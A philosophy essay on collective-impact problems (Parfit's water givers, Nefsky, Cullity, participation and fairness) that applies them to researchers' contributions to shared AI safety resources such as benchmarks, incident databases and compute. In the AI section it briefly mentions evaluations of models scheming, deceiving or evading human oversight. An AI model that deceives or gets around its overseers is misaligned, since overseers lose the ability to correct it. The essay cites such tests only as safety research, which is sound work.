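In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) calls a reason *instrumental* if it concerns an act's power to influence an outcome. She thinks an act can have this power without making a difference. Other reasons might come from what an act expresses, or from what people owe each other as members of a group. Nefsky accepts that such reasons exist but argues that they cannot solve the problem unless they rest on an instrumental reason.

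### Duties that belong to the group

The givers can relieve the men's thirst only together, so perhaps the duty to relieve it belongs to them as a group. Unlike a company or a university, the givers have no procedure for making decisions. In a chapter of *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), edited by Campbell and Torpman, Vuko Andrić discusses whether such unstructured groups can have duties. He lists Frank Jackson's 1987 work on group morality among the accounts on which a group's duties do not rest on the duties of its members. On such an account, the givers may have a duty to fill the cart, but nothing follows about any particular giver. The sceptic can accept this, so a group duty does not answer her unless something connects it to the individual.

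Schroeder (2013), in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, sees an advantage in a loose connection between a group's duty and its members' duties. Most people think we must give something to charity but may decide when to give, to whom, and roughly how much. This is puzzling because a duty is something we have to do, which seems to leave no such choice. Schroeder's solution is that the strict duty falls on the group, which leaves its members some latitude. But a giver in the desert case has one pint of water and one decision to make, so latitude could only mean permission to keep the water.

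Cullity argues for the group's duty from premises that the sceptic accepts:

1. If the givers could only carry their pints to individual men or do nothing, it would be wrong for them to do nothing.
2. If they could also pool their water, pooling would be the best of the three, because it would give the men more relief.
3. Therefore, if they can only pool their water or do nothing, doing nothing is at least as wrong as before.

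The third step removes an alternative, which can change how the remaining ones compare. Cullity gives the example of an official who must carry out whichever policy wins a vote. One voter ranks the policies C, A, B, two rank them A, C, B, and three rank them B, C, A. A first choice scores three points, a second two and a third one, and a ballot doesn't count if its first choice is unavailable. If all three policies are available, C wins with 13 points to B's 12 and A's 11. If only A and B are available, B wins by 11 points to 9, so it would be wrong to choose A. But if only A and C are available, A wins by 8 points to 7, although C was the best of the three.

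Cullity therefore adds some conditions. How much better one alternative is than another must not depend on whether a third is available. The best alternative must not be best because of the sacrifice it requires from the person who chooses it, since giving up your life to save several people may be better than easily saving one and still not be your duty. He also excludes dilemmas in which every choice is wrong. Pooling water seems to meet all these conditions, because it relieves more thirst for the same sacrifice.

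The sceptic agrees that the givers as a group should pool their water. She rejects the second step only when it is applied to a single giver. Cullity concedes this, and so far he claims only that the givers would *collectively* act wrongly by doing nothing. He later appeals to fairness to extend this claim to individuals.

Andrić examines accounts that work in the opposite direction and base the group's duty on duties its members already have. On these accounts, the givers have a duty to fill the cart because they would fill it, or would be likely to, if each did what he individually ought to do. There are several suggestions about what that is:

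- Each giver should take steps to turn the givers into an organised group that can make decisions.
- Each should work out what they would best do together, and then do his own part in it.
- Each should be prepared to pour if he is sure enough that the others will.
- Each should care enough about what is at stake to notice what would relieve the men, and to act on it when he can.

The sceptic can easily answer the last suggestion. A giver who cares about the men will look for something that relieves them, and she thinks his own pint does not. The second suggestion avoids this reply because the giver asks "What should we do?" before he asks what he should do himself. But the sceptic will ask why he should act on the answer to the first question when his own part in the plan achieves nothing.

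Andrić also argues that it would be circular to explain the group's duty to fill the cart by saying that each giver must help the group do its duty. Nor is it enough to say that each must help because filling the cart would be the best thing for the group to do, since some collective acts go beyond duty and a group may not have to do whatever is best. And if every benefit is noticeable, Otsuka's loop implies that no number of pints is best. It is also unclear why the givers should organise just because they would have a duty to fill the cart if they were organised. Similarly, Andrić notes, I can give myself an obligation by making a promise, but that alone is no reason to make one.

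The men's thirst is a better reason to organise. People who could relieve suffering only together have reason to organise, whether or not they already share a duty. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, takes this approach to harms that many uncoordinated acts produce, such as climate change and gentrification. Kahn thinks our main duty is to work towards institutions that will prevent these harms reliably and share the burden fairly. An organiser may persuade hundreds of givers, so the sceptic has less reason to call this effort useless. But a reason to organise does not settle what a giver should do with his own pint if he has failed to organise anyone.

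### Taking part in what others do

Someone might think that what we take part in matters in itself. Under Parfit's principle C7, an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. According to Christopher Kutz's account in *Complicity* (2000), which Nefsky discusses in her 2015 paper, people act together when each intends to do his part in a shared project. Suppose two people are having a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other is fetching drinks from the car. Kutz thinks that both owe the gardener some response, because the picnic belongs to both of them.

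But the person who went to the car did nothing wrong. We may owe an apology for what we did together even if we had no reason to act differently. Kutz could answer that a torturer, unlike the picnicker, can foresee what the shared project will lead to. That answer would still not cover drivers or shoppers, who usually have no shared project.

In "Participation and Superfluity" (2020), Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren drop the requirement that participants share an intention. They borrow Kagan's distinction between the outcome that matters, such as the men's thirst, and the *underlying dimension*, the quantity people add to, such as the water in the cart. On Nefsky's account of their view, you participate in causing an outcome if you add to this quantity and enough others do too for the outcome to come about. On this view, you have a reason to participate in a group that benefits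 others and a reason not to participate in one that harms them.

On this account, a giver has reason to pour because he would participate in relieving the men, even if his own pint relieved nobody. The sceptic cannot deny that the giver's pint adds to the water. But the giver might not know whether enough others will pour, so Wieland and van Oeveren also counted participation in a merely possible group as a reason. Nefsky objects that she would then have a reason not to walk down a quiet street, since she would belong to a possible group in which the whole city walked down it at once and people were crushed. Wieland has since excluded groups that can no longer form.

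Nefsky's main objection is that merely adding to a quantity gives us no moral reason. She imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 note, another has a $10 note, and a third has only a quarter. If the first two put in their money, the hikers get three bars. The quarter would raise the total from $15 to $15.25 without buying another bar, and it wouldn't buy one if only one of the others paid either. Yet by adding it, the third person would participate in feeding the hikers, so Wieland and van Oeveren have to say that she has a moral reason to add it.

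In another case, a villain opens the locks on a canal to drown a man who can't swim. You jump in to rescue him, and your body raises the water level by an amount that could not affect whether he drowns. The account implies that, because you raised the water level, you are participating in the drowning and have some reason to stay out. The man's life would outweigh any such reason, but Nefsky doubts that there is one.

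A defender could say that the quarter and the rise in the canal are useless in any combination, whereas many pints together relieve the men. This difference is real, but it concerns what the contributions can bring about. Nefsky thinks we had this in mind when we found it plausible that participation matters.

The account also gives too little guidance about how much to contribute. Wieland and van Oeveren say that participation has no degrees, so a giver who adds a drop participates as fully as one who adds a pint. If a drop is a thousandth of a pint and every giver adds one, the cart will hold one pint and each man will get a drop. A reason that the givers could satisfy in this way does not explain why each should give his pint. Nefsky calls this the *disconnect problem*. Kutz's view also has this problem if someone can do his part merely by showing support, because a giver could then keep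 his water and wear a T-shirt with a slogan instead.

The natural fix is to say that a larger contribution makes you more of a participant. Nefsky replies that this is only sometimes true. Speaking more in class may make you more of a participant, but taking up two seats at a concert does not. If pints are as useless as the sceptic says, pouring more water seems more like taking up a second seat than speaking more in class.

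Another problem arises when other people's choices no longer affect the outcome. Suppose a reliable machine will fill the cart with whatever the givers leave out. On the original account, each giver has the same reason to pour as before. On Wieland's 2022 account, the reason is stronger the more certain the group is to succeed, so it would be strongest when the machine guarantees success. Nefsky thinks this is backwards, because the men need the givers' water only if there is no machine.

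Participation is more convincing as an explanation of why someone may have a reason to avoid involvement in harm that will happen anyway. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research. If he refuses, someone else will take it and do at least as much harm. Many people think George has some reason to refuse even so, and Nefsky feels the same about the last Harmless Torturer, whose victims will be in agony whatever he does. She treats involvement in already inevitable harm as a separate problem. Torpman (2024), in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*, also argues that people can have a reason to avoid contributing causally to a harm they cannot reduce.

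Reasons that do not depend on making a difference are stronger for the torturers than for the givers. Not wanting to be one of the people who hurt someone is a good reason not to press a button, but wanting to be one of the people who helped seems a poor reason to pour unless pouring helps.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks that it does. Her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, argues that the whole puzzle depends on a natural but mistaken assumption, that we can help to bring about an outcome only if we make a difference to it. She developed her alternative in "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017). Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out its two conditions. An act of a certain type can help to bring about an outcome if and only if, when the person acts:

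1. The outcome might fail to occur, at least partly because too few people act in this way.
2. The outcome might occur, at least partly because enough people do.

When both conditions hold, the person has a reason to do the act because it is not superfluous. The act helps to relieve the men only if they do get relief afterwards. The table applies the conditions to a giver in several situations.

| Situation | Might relief fail for lack of pints? | Might enough pints bring relief? | Reason to pour? |
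|---|---|---|---|
| The cart holds 100 pints and 900 givers are still deciding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cart is full | No | Yes | No |
| A machine will fill whatever space is left | No | Yes | No |
| The driver has abandoned the cart for good | No | No | No |

These verdicts match Parfit's on both the ordinary cart and the full one. They differ from the sceptic's because the sceptic holds everyone else's choices fixed and asks what would change if one giver acted differently, while Nefsky asks whether the outcome still depends on what all the undecided givers do.

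Helping to bring about an outcome also takes more than being part of its cause. In Asker's example, the passengers on a leaking ship bail out water with buckets, unaware that infallible pumps will start just before it is too late. If they bail fast enough, each bucketful is part of what keeps the ship afloat. But the ship was never going to sink, so no bucketful helps to save it. By contrast, a vote cast while the result is still open can help a candidate win, even if she wins easily.

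The account has trouble with a giver who knows that he is last. If 999 pints are in the cart, nobody else is coming and one more pint would make no man feel better, then the men's relief is already settled, and the account's conditions give him no reason to pour. If everyone before him knew that he would therefore keep his pint, the 999th giver would be in the same position, and so on back towards the first hundred. This reasoning holds only if the order is fixed and everyone is certain that the others act only on reasons of this kind. Without that certainty, the earlier givers can still help, but the last giver would need some other reason.

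Asker tests the account against standards drawn from Nefsky's own criticisms of other views:

- *Weightiness.* The reason to contribute must be strong enough that a little pleasure or convenience does not easily outweigh it.
- *Generalizability.* The account must find a reason of this strength in all the cases that concern us, such as voting, emissions, eating meat and giving to charity.
- *Connectedness.* It must be a reason specifically to do the type of act that could collectively bring about the outcome.

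Asker does not insist that every solution must meet these standards, only that Nefsky's fails by them.

The difficulty about weight arises because, for Nefsky, the strength of a helping reason depends on how much is at stake, how large a causal contribution the act could make, and how open the outcome is. If the giver thinks that hardly anyone else will pour, or that a rescue team will almost certainly reach the men first, his reason is weaker, because his pint could still help but probably won't. For someone deciding whether to buy a chicken, outside factors have more influence. A government might ban factory farming whatever shoppers do, or producers might find new customers abroad. The shopper's reason then rests on a small chance of making a small contribution, and Nefsky had criticised appeals to expected effects for producing reasons this weak.

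Nefsky could say that a helping reason is strong to begin with, because each pint makes progress by bringing every man a drop closer to relief, whatever the other givers do. Asker answers that someone who appeals to expected effects could likewise count any increase in the chance of a good outcome as progress. The two approaches can therefore give a reason to help equal weight. Asker acknowledges that they still differ in where they apply. If the men's relief has no threshold and no single pint has any chance of changing it, the giver has a helping reason but no expected effect.

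Ignorance does not make the reason much stronger. A giver who wrongly believes his pint could help may have a subjective reason to pour. But Asker points out that the belief needs some evidence, because otherwise people could give themselves moral reasons by staying uninformed.

As for connectedness, it is unclear which type of act the conditions are about. If it is "pouring a pint", someone who pours nine-tenths of a pint is doing something else. If it is "pouring water", a single drop counts, and the account seems to have the same fault that Nefsky found in Wieland and van Oeveren's. Nefsky can reply that the reason to pour a pint is much stronger because it contributes more. Asker thinks that this goes a long way towards a solution but does not provide a reason *specifically* to do enough. In 2023, Nefsky set a lower standard, allowing that a view on which we have some reason to add a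 single molecule could be adequate if the reason to add a pint were substantially stronger.

By that standard, the account works well in the desert case. It is harder to apply to a demonstration or an online campaign, which may help to reduce emissions without adding to a measurable quantity, such as pints of water. Asker suggests that different accounts may suit different cases.

Kahn uses Nefsky's account to support a duty of restraint in urgent cases, where people cannot create an effective institution in time. Kahn thinks this duty would protect people better than one based on Parfit's principles, because we must expect many people to ignore any principle that no authority enforces. Parfit's C10 does not require a giver to pour if he believes that too few others will, but on Nefsky's account he can have a reason to help as long as enough of them still might.

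### Making relief more secure

Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Touborg hold that we have a reason to make a good outcome more secure, so that it would take a larger change in circumstances to prevent it.

Suppose it takes 600 pints to end the men's severe thirst, and 750 other people each pour in one pint. If you keep your pint, the men would still be in severe thirst only if at least 151 of the others had kept theirs. If you pour yours in, at least 152 of the others would have had to keep theirs. The men get relief either way, but your pint makes it slightly more secure. If only 300 others pour, the men need 300 more pints without yours and 299 more with it, so your pint makes their continued thirst slightly less secure.

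The figure of 600 is not essential. Wherever we put the boundary, your pint moves the total one pint closer to it from below or one pint further above it. So it can do this on every acceptable definition of "severe thirst", even if it is indeterminate which pint ends it. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a 2026 paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, relies on security in cases where the world itself may not settle whether a contribution plays any causal role. It argues that people have a reason, which can be outweighed, to avoid making a harm more secure.

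This also applies to the two gunmen. Neither shot makes the difference between life and death, but each makes the death more secure. If only one gunman fires, a single change, such as his missing, would save the victim, whereas if both fire, two changes would be needed.

We can test the idea on the cases that caused trouble for participation. The quarter in the vending machine seems to secure nothing, because the hikers would get the same number of bars with or without it, whichever of the other two people kept their money. An extra pint also secures nothing if the cart is already full and nobody can take water out. But if a thousand givers have only promised to bring water, another promise protects the men in case one giver doesn't turn up. These verdicts seem right, but they depend on which changes in circumstances we consider. If we imagined a few coins falling out of the machine, the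 quarter would make the third bar more secure.

It is also unclear why security should matter if the outcome will be the same. If 151 givers might drop out, a wider margin is useful, but we could measure its value by how much it reduces the chance of failure, which is an expected effect of the kind the sceptic has already considered. If they certainly won't drop out, the margin doesn't protect the men from anything. Gunnemyr and Touborg respond by connecting security with causation. On the theory they use, a cause must make its effect more secure, so someone who makes a harm more secure may be partly responsible for it without having changed it. This answer is strong in the case of the gunmen. But a giver who raises the number of dropouts needed for failure from 151 to 152 has at best a slight reason of this kind, and it is hard to say how slight without going back to probabilities.

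### Fairness to the other contributors

Having argued that the givers collectively ought to fill the cart, Cullity says that someone who leaves this to the others treats them unfairly.

Cullity's model is *free-riding*, as when a passenger travels without a ticket on trains that rely on people's honesty. The passenger may insist that he claims no special privilege, since he thinks everyone else may travel free too. Cullity replies that the passenger acts unfairly even if he is consistent, because he relies on other people to do what they all ought to be doing together and leaves them to do it without him.

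Cullity considers the objection that people can also free-ride on something the group ought not to produce, perhaps because it costs too much. In that case, there seems to be no collective duty for the free rider to neglect. But if the free rider knew the price when he took the benefit, he has broken a convention that people who take such goods must pay for them. We all have reason to maintain this convention, because it gives us the chance to enjoy goods on those terms.

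Cullity thinks that a giver who keeps his pint, though not a free rider, acts wrongly for the same reason a free rider does. He relies on the other givers to meet a duty that is also his. This applies even to the last pint, and to an aid fund where one donation would affect nobody. It does not apply when nobody has poured, because the giver is then leaving no work to others. Cullity allows that there may be other reasons to start pouring.

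That is a serious gap in the case of the torturers. Suppose each gets $50 for pressing his button. If most of them refuse the money, one who takes it is unfair to the rest. But if all thousand press, none of them takes advantage of anyone else's restraint. Fairness then provides no objection to the worst outcome, as Nefsky points out.

Glover had doubted that this kind of fairness matters. Suppose eight people need to get a car up a hill and six are enough to push it. If two sit and watch, the others have to push harder, so they have a complaint. But when someone stays at home instead of voting, the voters don't have to do any more, so Glover thinks that objecting to him is a dog-in-the-manger attitude. Nefsky thinks that this misses Cullity's point, because the people who voted would also have liked a day off, and they gave it up for something that everyone was supposed to do.

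Nefsky's own objection is that a useless act is nobody's share of the work. She imagines that the people pushing the car are joined by a man called Small, who has the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others find it no easier. Fairness might require Small to do some other job, but pushing would only waste his effort. Nefsky says that if one pint of water does nothing to relieve the men's thirst, the person who gives it is in Small's position. Cullity had answered that a pint is a perceptible contribution to the pool even if its effect on the men is imperceptible. Nefsky replies that being able to see the water does not show that it contributes to their relief.

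It may be unfair for one giver to keep his pint when the others have given up theirs, but this cannot be the reason to put the pint in the cart. He could correct the unfairness by pouring the pint on the ground. He would then have no more than anyone else, and the men would be no better off.

Nefsky finds the same difficulty in other moral theories. A generous person does not give away things that will do no good. A follower of Kant might object to the maxim "refrain from helping those in need", since nobody can rationally will that everyone act on it. But someone who keeps his pint of water is acting on that maxim only if the pint would have helped.

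The comparison with Small is unfair in one respect, because the other people pushing the car are strong. Suppose instead that thousands of people like Small push a car up a hill together, and that it would have moved just as well without any one of them. It would be strange to say that no one did a share of the work, since the car is at the top and nobody else pushed it. Nefsky agrees that each of them has a reason to push, and that pushing may well be their fair share. She thinks this is because each of them helps, so we have to explain how they help before we can appeal to fairness.

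Cullity's argument therefore needs some account of how a pint contributes to relief, but it can require someone to give a pint even when, on that account, the pint would not help. If the last giver finds 999 pints already in the cart, his own can no longer help in Nefsky's sense. Cullity would still say that he owes it, because the others gave theirs when most of them could have made the same excuse.

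## What researchers owe to shared AI safety resources

Each giver in the desert has one pint of water and one cart to pour it into. AI safety researchers also contribute to shared resources, such as tests, accident records and computing time, but they have more choice. Someone who writes a question for one test could have written it for another, or spent the time on their own research. Researchers' contributions also help people less directly than water does. Nobody feels the effect of an extra test question, and its value depends on what somebody learns or decides because of it.

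The people who run these pools don't mention Parfit or Otsuka when describing them, and the bioethicists who have borrowed Parfit's principle apply it to vaccines rather than AI. Others may have applied it to these pools. The calculations and the conclusions about researchers and laboratories below are inferences from the general debate, and none of these writers has defended them.

### Four shared resources

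Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions for testing AI systems. The paper of the same name (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) credits an organising team from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the company Scale AI, followed by a long list of people who supplied questions. According to *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving AI agents, the exam has 2,500 questions from experts in fields as different as topology and linguistics. It tests capability rather than safe behaviour, but anyone who wants to anticipate dangers needs to know what AI systems can do.

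Inspect Evals is a repository of evaluations, standard tests that anyone can run on a language model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created it with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described "dozens" of evaluations. By September 2025, Arcadia Impact, which maintains the repository, counted more than 90 and was asking for $50,000 to keep it running. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* catalogue includes tests of whether a model can work out how to get around human oversight, and 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

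The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems, and anyone can submit one. Atherton (2026) counts 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, ending with number 1618. Many of them happened earlier. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, notes that the incidents recorded in the ten months to October 2025 outnumbered those for the whole of 2024.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also gives safety researchers free use of a computing cluster, which it says has supported about 20 research labs. In April 2025 the cluster had 256 A100 GPUs, the processors on which researchers train and run AI models, in 32 machines of eight GPUs each, according to *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. That month the form for new users, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed, and capacity was so limited that the centre kept the cluster mainly for professors.

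### What one contribution adds

A model's score on a test is an average over the questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model answers half of them correctly. A different sample of the questions people could have asked would have given a slightly different score. The *standard error* measures how much the score would typically vary between samples. It equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. Adding one question reduces it by about 0.0008 points.

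The sceptic is right that nobody would notice such a change, but her argument works only if leaving the question out is guaranteed to make nobody worse off, and the researcher has no such guarantee. Suppose a company will release whichever of two models does better on a safety test. One would pass 51 per cent of all possible questions and the other 49 per cent. If we treat their scores as independent, a test with 1,000 questions ranks them correctly about 81 per cent of the time. Adding another question increases that by about 0.012 percentage points, so it has roughly a 1 in 8,400 chance of preventing the wrong choice. If the wrong choice would hurt people perceptibly, the sceptic has to count the question's expected effect on them.

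We therefore don't need Parfit's claim that unnoticeable benefits are real to explain why test questions matter. An extra question makes the score more precise, and precision is valuable because it makes a bad decision less likely. If no decision depends on the score, the extra question may do no good.

A benchmark needs many more questions to become much more precise. UK AISI lists Humanity's Last Exam with 3,000 questions, while *SCOPE* lists it with 2,500. For a model that answers half of them correctly, the standard error is 1.00 percentage points with 2,500 questions and 0.91 with 3,000. If each of the extra 500 questions came from a different expert, all 500 experts together would reduce the standard error by less than a tenth of a point.

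A search for a rare failure works differently. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every 10,000 runs of some test. The chance that *n* runs produce such instructions at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent after 10,000 runs. One more run raises that chance by about 1 in 27,000. After 100,000 runs, somebody has almost certainly seen the failure, and the next run raises the chance by about 1 in 220 million.

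These figures apply to a researcher who does not know what the earlier runs found. If he knows that someone has seen the failure, he has no reason to keep looking for it, though he may want to confirm it or measure how often it happens. Parfit's C13 would release him, as it would the latecomer at the full cart. If he knows that nobody has seen the failure and is certain that it exists, his next run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, however many have failed before. Usually he won't be certain. If he started out thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that the failure exists, 10,000 runs without finding it reduce that to about 27 per cent, and his next run has a 1 in 37,000 chance of finding it.

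The same runs may also reveal other, rarer failures, and the search for those may have barely begun when the search for the more common failure is practically over. If a rarer failure occurs once in a million runs, the next run after the first 100,000 has about a 1 in 1.1 million chance of being the first to show it. That is 200 times its chance of being the first to show the more common failure.

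Nefsky's account applies to the search while it is still open, because the failure might go undetected for lack of runs, and enough runs might reveal it. A run that finds nothing does not help reveal the failure, but the researcher still had good reason to try it. The run can also be useful to others if the researcher publishes the result.

Donations for computing power may have no effect until they pay for a whole machine. If a fund buys machines with eight GPUs each and a hundred equal donations pay for one machine, the calculation is the same as for the barrels of water. A donor who has no idea how close the fund is to its next purchase adds 0.08 of a GPU in expectation, or less if the fund has buffers.

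The fund could remove the uncertainty by publishing its balance. A donor who learns that the fund is one donation short of a machine has a strong reason to give. If the fund is ninety donations short and the appeal closes in an hour, she should probably give elsewhere, unless the fund will keep the money for later. An appeal like Arcadia Impact's may have such a threshold if the maintainers could not continue on much less than they asked for.

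### Early and late contributions

Otsuka's example of the half-full cart shows that people can have good reason both to start filling a shared pool and to stop before it is full. The same is true of shared research, but how quickly further contributions lose value depends on the kind of pool.

| Contributions already made | Cut in standard error from one more question | Added chance of seeing the failure from one more run |
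|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.025 points | 0.0099 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 points | 0.0090 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 points | 0.0037 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 0.0000008 points | 0.0000005 percentage points |

The thousandth question added to a test is worth about a thirtieth as much as the hundredth, while the value of the thousandth run in a search is less than a tenth lower than that of the hundredth. The value of another run then falls almost to zero between 10,000 runs and 100,000. So a researcher with an hour to spare might reasonably skip a test that already has a thousand questions and contribute to a search that already has a thousand runs.

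We can estimate when a researcher should stop adding questions to a test. If a model passes half of a test with *n* questions, another question reduces the standard error by about 25/*n*^(3/2) percentage points. Suppose the researcher's best alternative use of the time needed to write one question would do as much good as a reduction of *v* points. The researcher should then add questions until the test has about (25/*v*)^(2/3) of them. If *v* is 0.001, the test should have about 855 questions. If the alternative would do a tenth as much good, the test should have about 3,970, which is less than five times as many.

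This estimate assumes that reductions of the same size are equally valuable, which often isn't true. If nobody will rely on a test until its standard error is below two points, the test needs more than 625 questions to be of any use. The first few hundred are then worth writing only if enough others are likely to follow. So researchers shouldn't always leave a large pool for a new one just because the new one has fewer contributions. A researcher may need to recruit others before his own contribution is worth making.

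A test's subject can matter more than its size. UK AISI's catalogue has six entries under "scheming", which includes deception and attempts to evade oversight, and about twenty under "reasoning". Someone who could write a good evaluation of either kind would probably do more for safety by adding a seventh test of scheming than another test of reasoning. But this doesn't follow from the numbers alone, since one of the existing six might already measure the same thing as the new one.

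Parfit's C10 is a poor guide to these choices, because it requires people to contribute only when they would do the most good by *all* contributing. Researchers would do very little good if they all wrote questions for the same exam. Together, they should divide their time sensibly among many pools, and most of them will then have no duty to contribute to any particular one.

If the organisers of an exam accept only a fixed number of questions, each accepted question displaces another. The author's contribution is then the improvement over the question that would otherwise have been used. That improvement may be large if the question is brilliant and zero if it is merely adequate.

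### Contributions that make a pool worse

Unlike a pint of clean water added to the cart, a test question or incident report can make the shared pool worse, and contributors sometimes find it hard to tell whether theirs will.

In the simplest case, someone submits an exact copy of one of the 1,000 questions, nobody removes it, and the model answers both versions the same way. The copy gives that question double weight, which raises the standard error by about 0.0008 points, as much as a new question would have lowered it.

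A question with a wrong official answer distorts the score. Suppose a hundred people each add one such question to a benchmark of 1,000, and a model gets no credit on any of them. If the model answered half of the original questions correctly, its score falls from 50 per cent to 45.5. That drop is about three times the standard error, though no single question lowers the score by more than 0.05 points. The hundred careless contributors are in the same position as the drivers with broken exhaust purifiers. If small contributions to a pool can be worth making, small errors in it are worth avoiding, so nobody can consistently take credit for a small contribution while excusing a small error.

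Poor contributions also take up maintainers' time. Arcadia Impact says its maintainers help contributors to add evaluations, bring them up to standard and adjust them in response to users. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes lessons from the problems that arose in the first eight months of this work. If a maintainer spends ten hours repairing one submission and could have added two good ones in that time, the repository ends up with one fewer evaluation than it would have had, though the contributor may notice only that his was added.

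The view that we have reason to participate regardless of what our participation achieves is a poor guide here. Someone who submits a duplicate item participates in building the test as much as anyone else, but should not have submitted it.

A pool can also be unrepresentative, a problem that Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) discuss for medical records research in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*. In one review they cite, about half of patients agreed to let researchers use their records. Another review compared patients who agreed with those who refused and found differences in age, sex, race, education, income and health, but no consistent pattern that researchers could correct for. Other authors have argued that the distortion is usually small, but Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that nobody can know its size without results from the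 patients who were left out.

Incident reports have similar gaps. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, invites reports from sources outside the English-speaking world and describes searching news from the Balkans for incidents that the database had missed. A project at MIT, which uses a language model to classify the database's reports by severity and type of harm, warns that the reports depend on what the public and experts submit. Another report of a kind the database already has many of won't fill the gaps, and may make that kind look more common than it is.

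Suppose a test measures two equally important skills, but 900 of its 1,000 questions cover the first and only 100 cover the second. A model that answers 60 per cent of the first group correctly and 40 per cent of the second scores 58 per cent overall. The organisers can correct the imbalance by weighting the skills equally, which gives a score of 50 per cent. A new question on the neglected skill then reduces the standard error of the overall score by about 80 times as much as a new question on the other. So a researcher who knows a neglected subject or language may have a much stronger reason to contribute than the size of the question pool suggests.

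### The duty to take part in medical research

Bioethicists have argued for two decades about whether people have a duty to volunteer for medical studies. The comparison is close because researchers estimate how well a treatment works by averaging many patients' results. One more patient among a thousand improves that estimate about as little as one more question improves a test.

In 2005 the British bioethicist John Harris argued that we have a duty to support research, because we ought to prevent serious harm when we can do so without an unreasonable burden, and because it is unfair to accept the benefits of research without supporting it. Iain Brassington replied that people already pay for medicine through taxes and insurance, and that one person's contribution to an important discovery would probably be "nugatory", or worthless. In *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, Chan and Harris (2008)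 answer that each person owes a fair share of what the whole institution needs. They compare a nugatory contribution to a vaccination that fails to work, which is still part of the collective effort that makes the community immune, even though it may add nothing to that immunity.

The sceptic can agree that the collective effort is valuable and still ask why she should add something worthless to it. Chan and Harris answer her better when they focus on the outcome. If a swimmer is drowning and the lifeguard has wandered off, the people on the beach can't excuse themselves by saying that they paid his wages. Their duty is to see that the swimmer is saved, and one rescuer can discharge it for all of them. Chan and Harris conclude that once "the job is done" nobody has to do more. This fits the search for a failure, which one person can complete for everyone. It is harder to apply to the estimate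 of an average, which researchers can always make more precise, and Chan and Harris admit that it is hard to say when research is finished.

In *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* (2009), Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer rejected both of Harris's grounds. They thought that a general duty to do good would be far too demanding, and that someone who stays out of a study does not free-ride on the volunteers, because joining would not lighten the volunteers' burden. They argued instead that medical knowledge is a public good and that everyone should do a fair share to supply it. Likewise, a driver whose catalytic converter has worn out should replace it for the sake of clean air, although this saves other drivers nothing.

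But Schaefer and colleagues do not explain what one catalytic converter does for the air. They require people to take part only if the burden is smaller than the benefit they get from medical research as a whole. That compares the burden of one person's participation with the benefit of everybody's, nearly all of which she would receive anyway. To answer the sceptic, they would need to show that her own participation has some expected effect or helps in some other way. They cite an estimate that trials would take one year instead of four if 10 per cent of cancer patients joined rather than 5 per cent, which is a bigger improvement than we would expect from doubling the rate of recruitment. If the estimate is right, extra volunteers are very valuable on average, but we cannot infer from it what any single one adds.

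Their account is more useful on how much a person owes. They compare volunteering to peer review. A scholar who relies on others to review her papers should do her fair share of reviewing, but she may turn down some requests, and nobody can say exactly how many she must accept. They would change the default so that people take part unless they have a good reason not to. They also judge a study by what people could expect when it began, so a volunteer's reason to join does not disappear if the treatment turns out to be useless. A researcher who writes a good test question should judge his effort the same way if the test later goes out of use.

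Critics doubt that the duty requires taking part in medical research in particular. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, a reply to Harris, argues that beneficence and fairness require us to help others and reciprocate their sacrifices, but leave us free to choose when, where and how. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, adds that many studies prevent no harm, because they confirm what doctors already know or nobody puts their results into practice. Giving blood or donating to disaster relief would prevent harm more reliably.

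Ploug is responding partly to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who propose a "collective duty of easy rescue". Under this duty, when many people can produce a large benefit by each making a small sacrifice, each of them ought to contribute. Ploug objects that this is a duty to benefit others at little sacrifice, not a duty to rescue them. We must pull a drowning child out of a pond, but we don't have to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing in it. The principle also has no exception for a surplus, so read literally, it requires the latecomer to pour his pint into the full cart.

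Contributing can also be more of a burden than it looks. Ploug cites studies in which 12 to 15 per cent of patients kept information from medical staff because they worried about privacy. Contributions to AI safety pools can put other people at risk as well. An incident report may expose the person who was harmed, and a detailed account of how to make a model misbehave could help someone who wants to do it. A contributor has to weigh these risks even when the contribution takes only a few minutes.

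Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu (2018), in *The moral obligation to be vaccinated*, make the most direct use of Parfit. They apply C10 to vaccination, using Otsuka's name for it, the "Principle of Group Beneficence". They have the same problem with its fourth condition as Otsuka did. If one person dislikes vaccines, it seems better that everyone is vaccinated except her, and the same reasoning applies to each other person who dislikes them.

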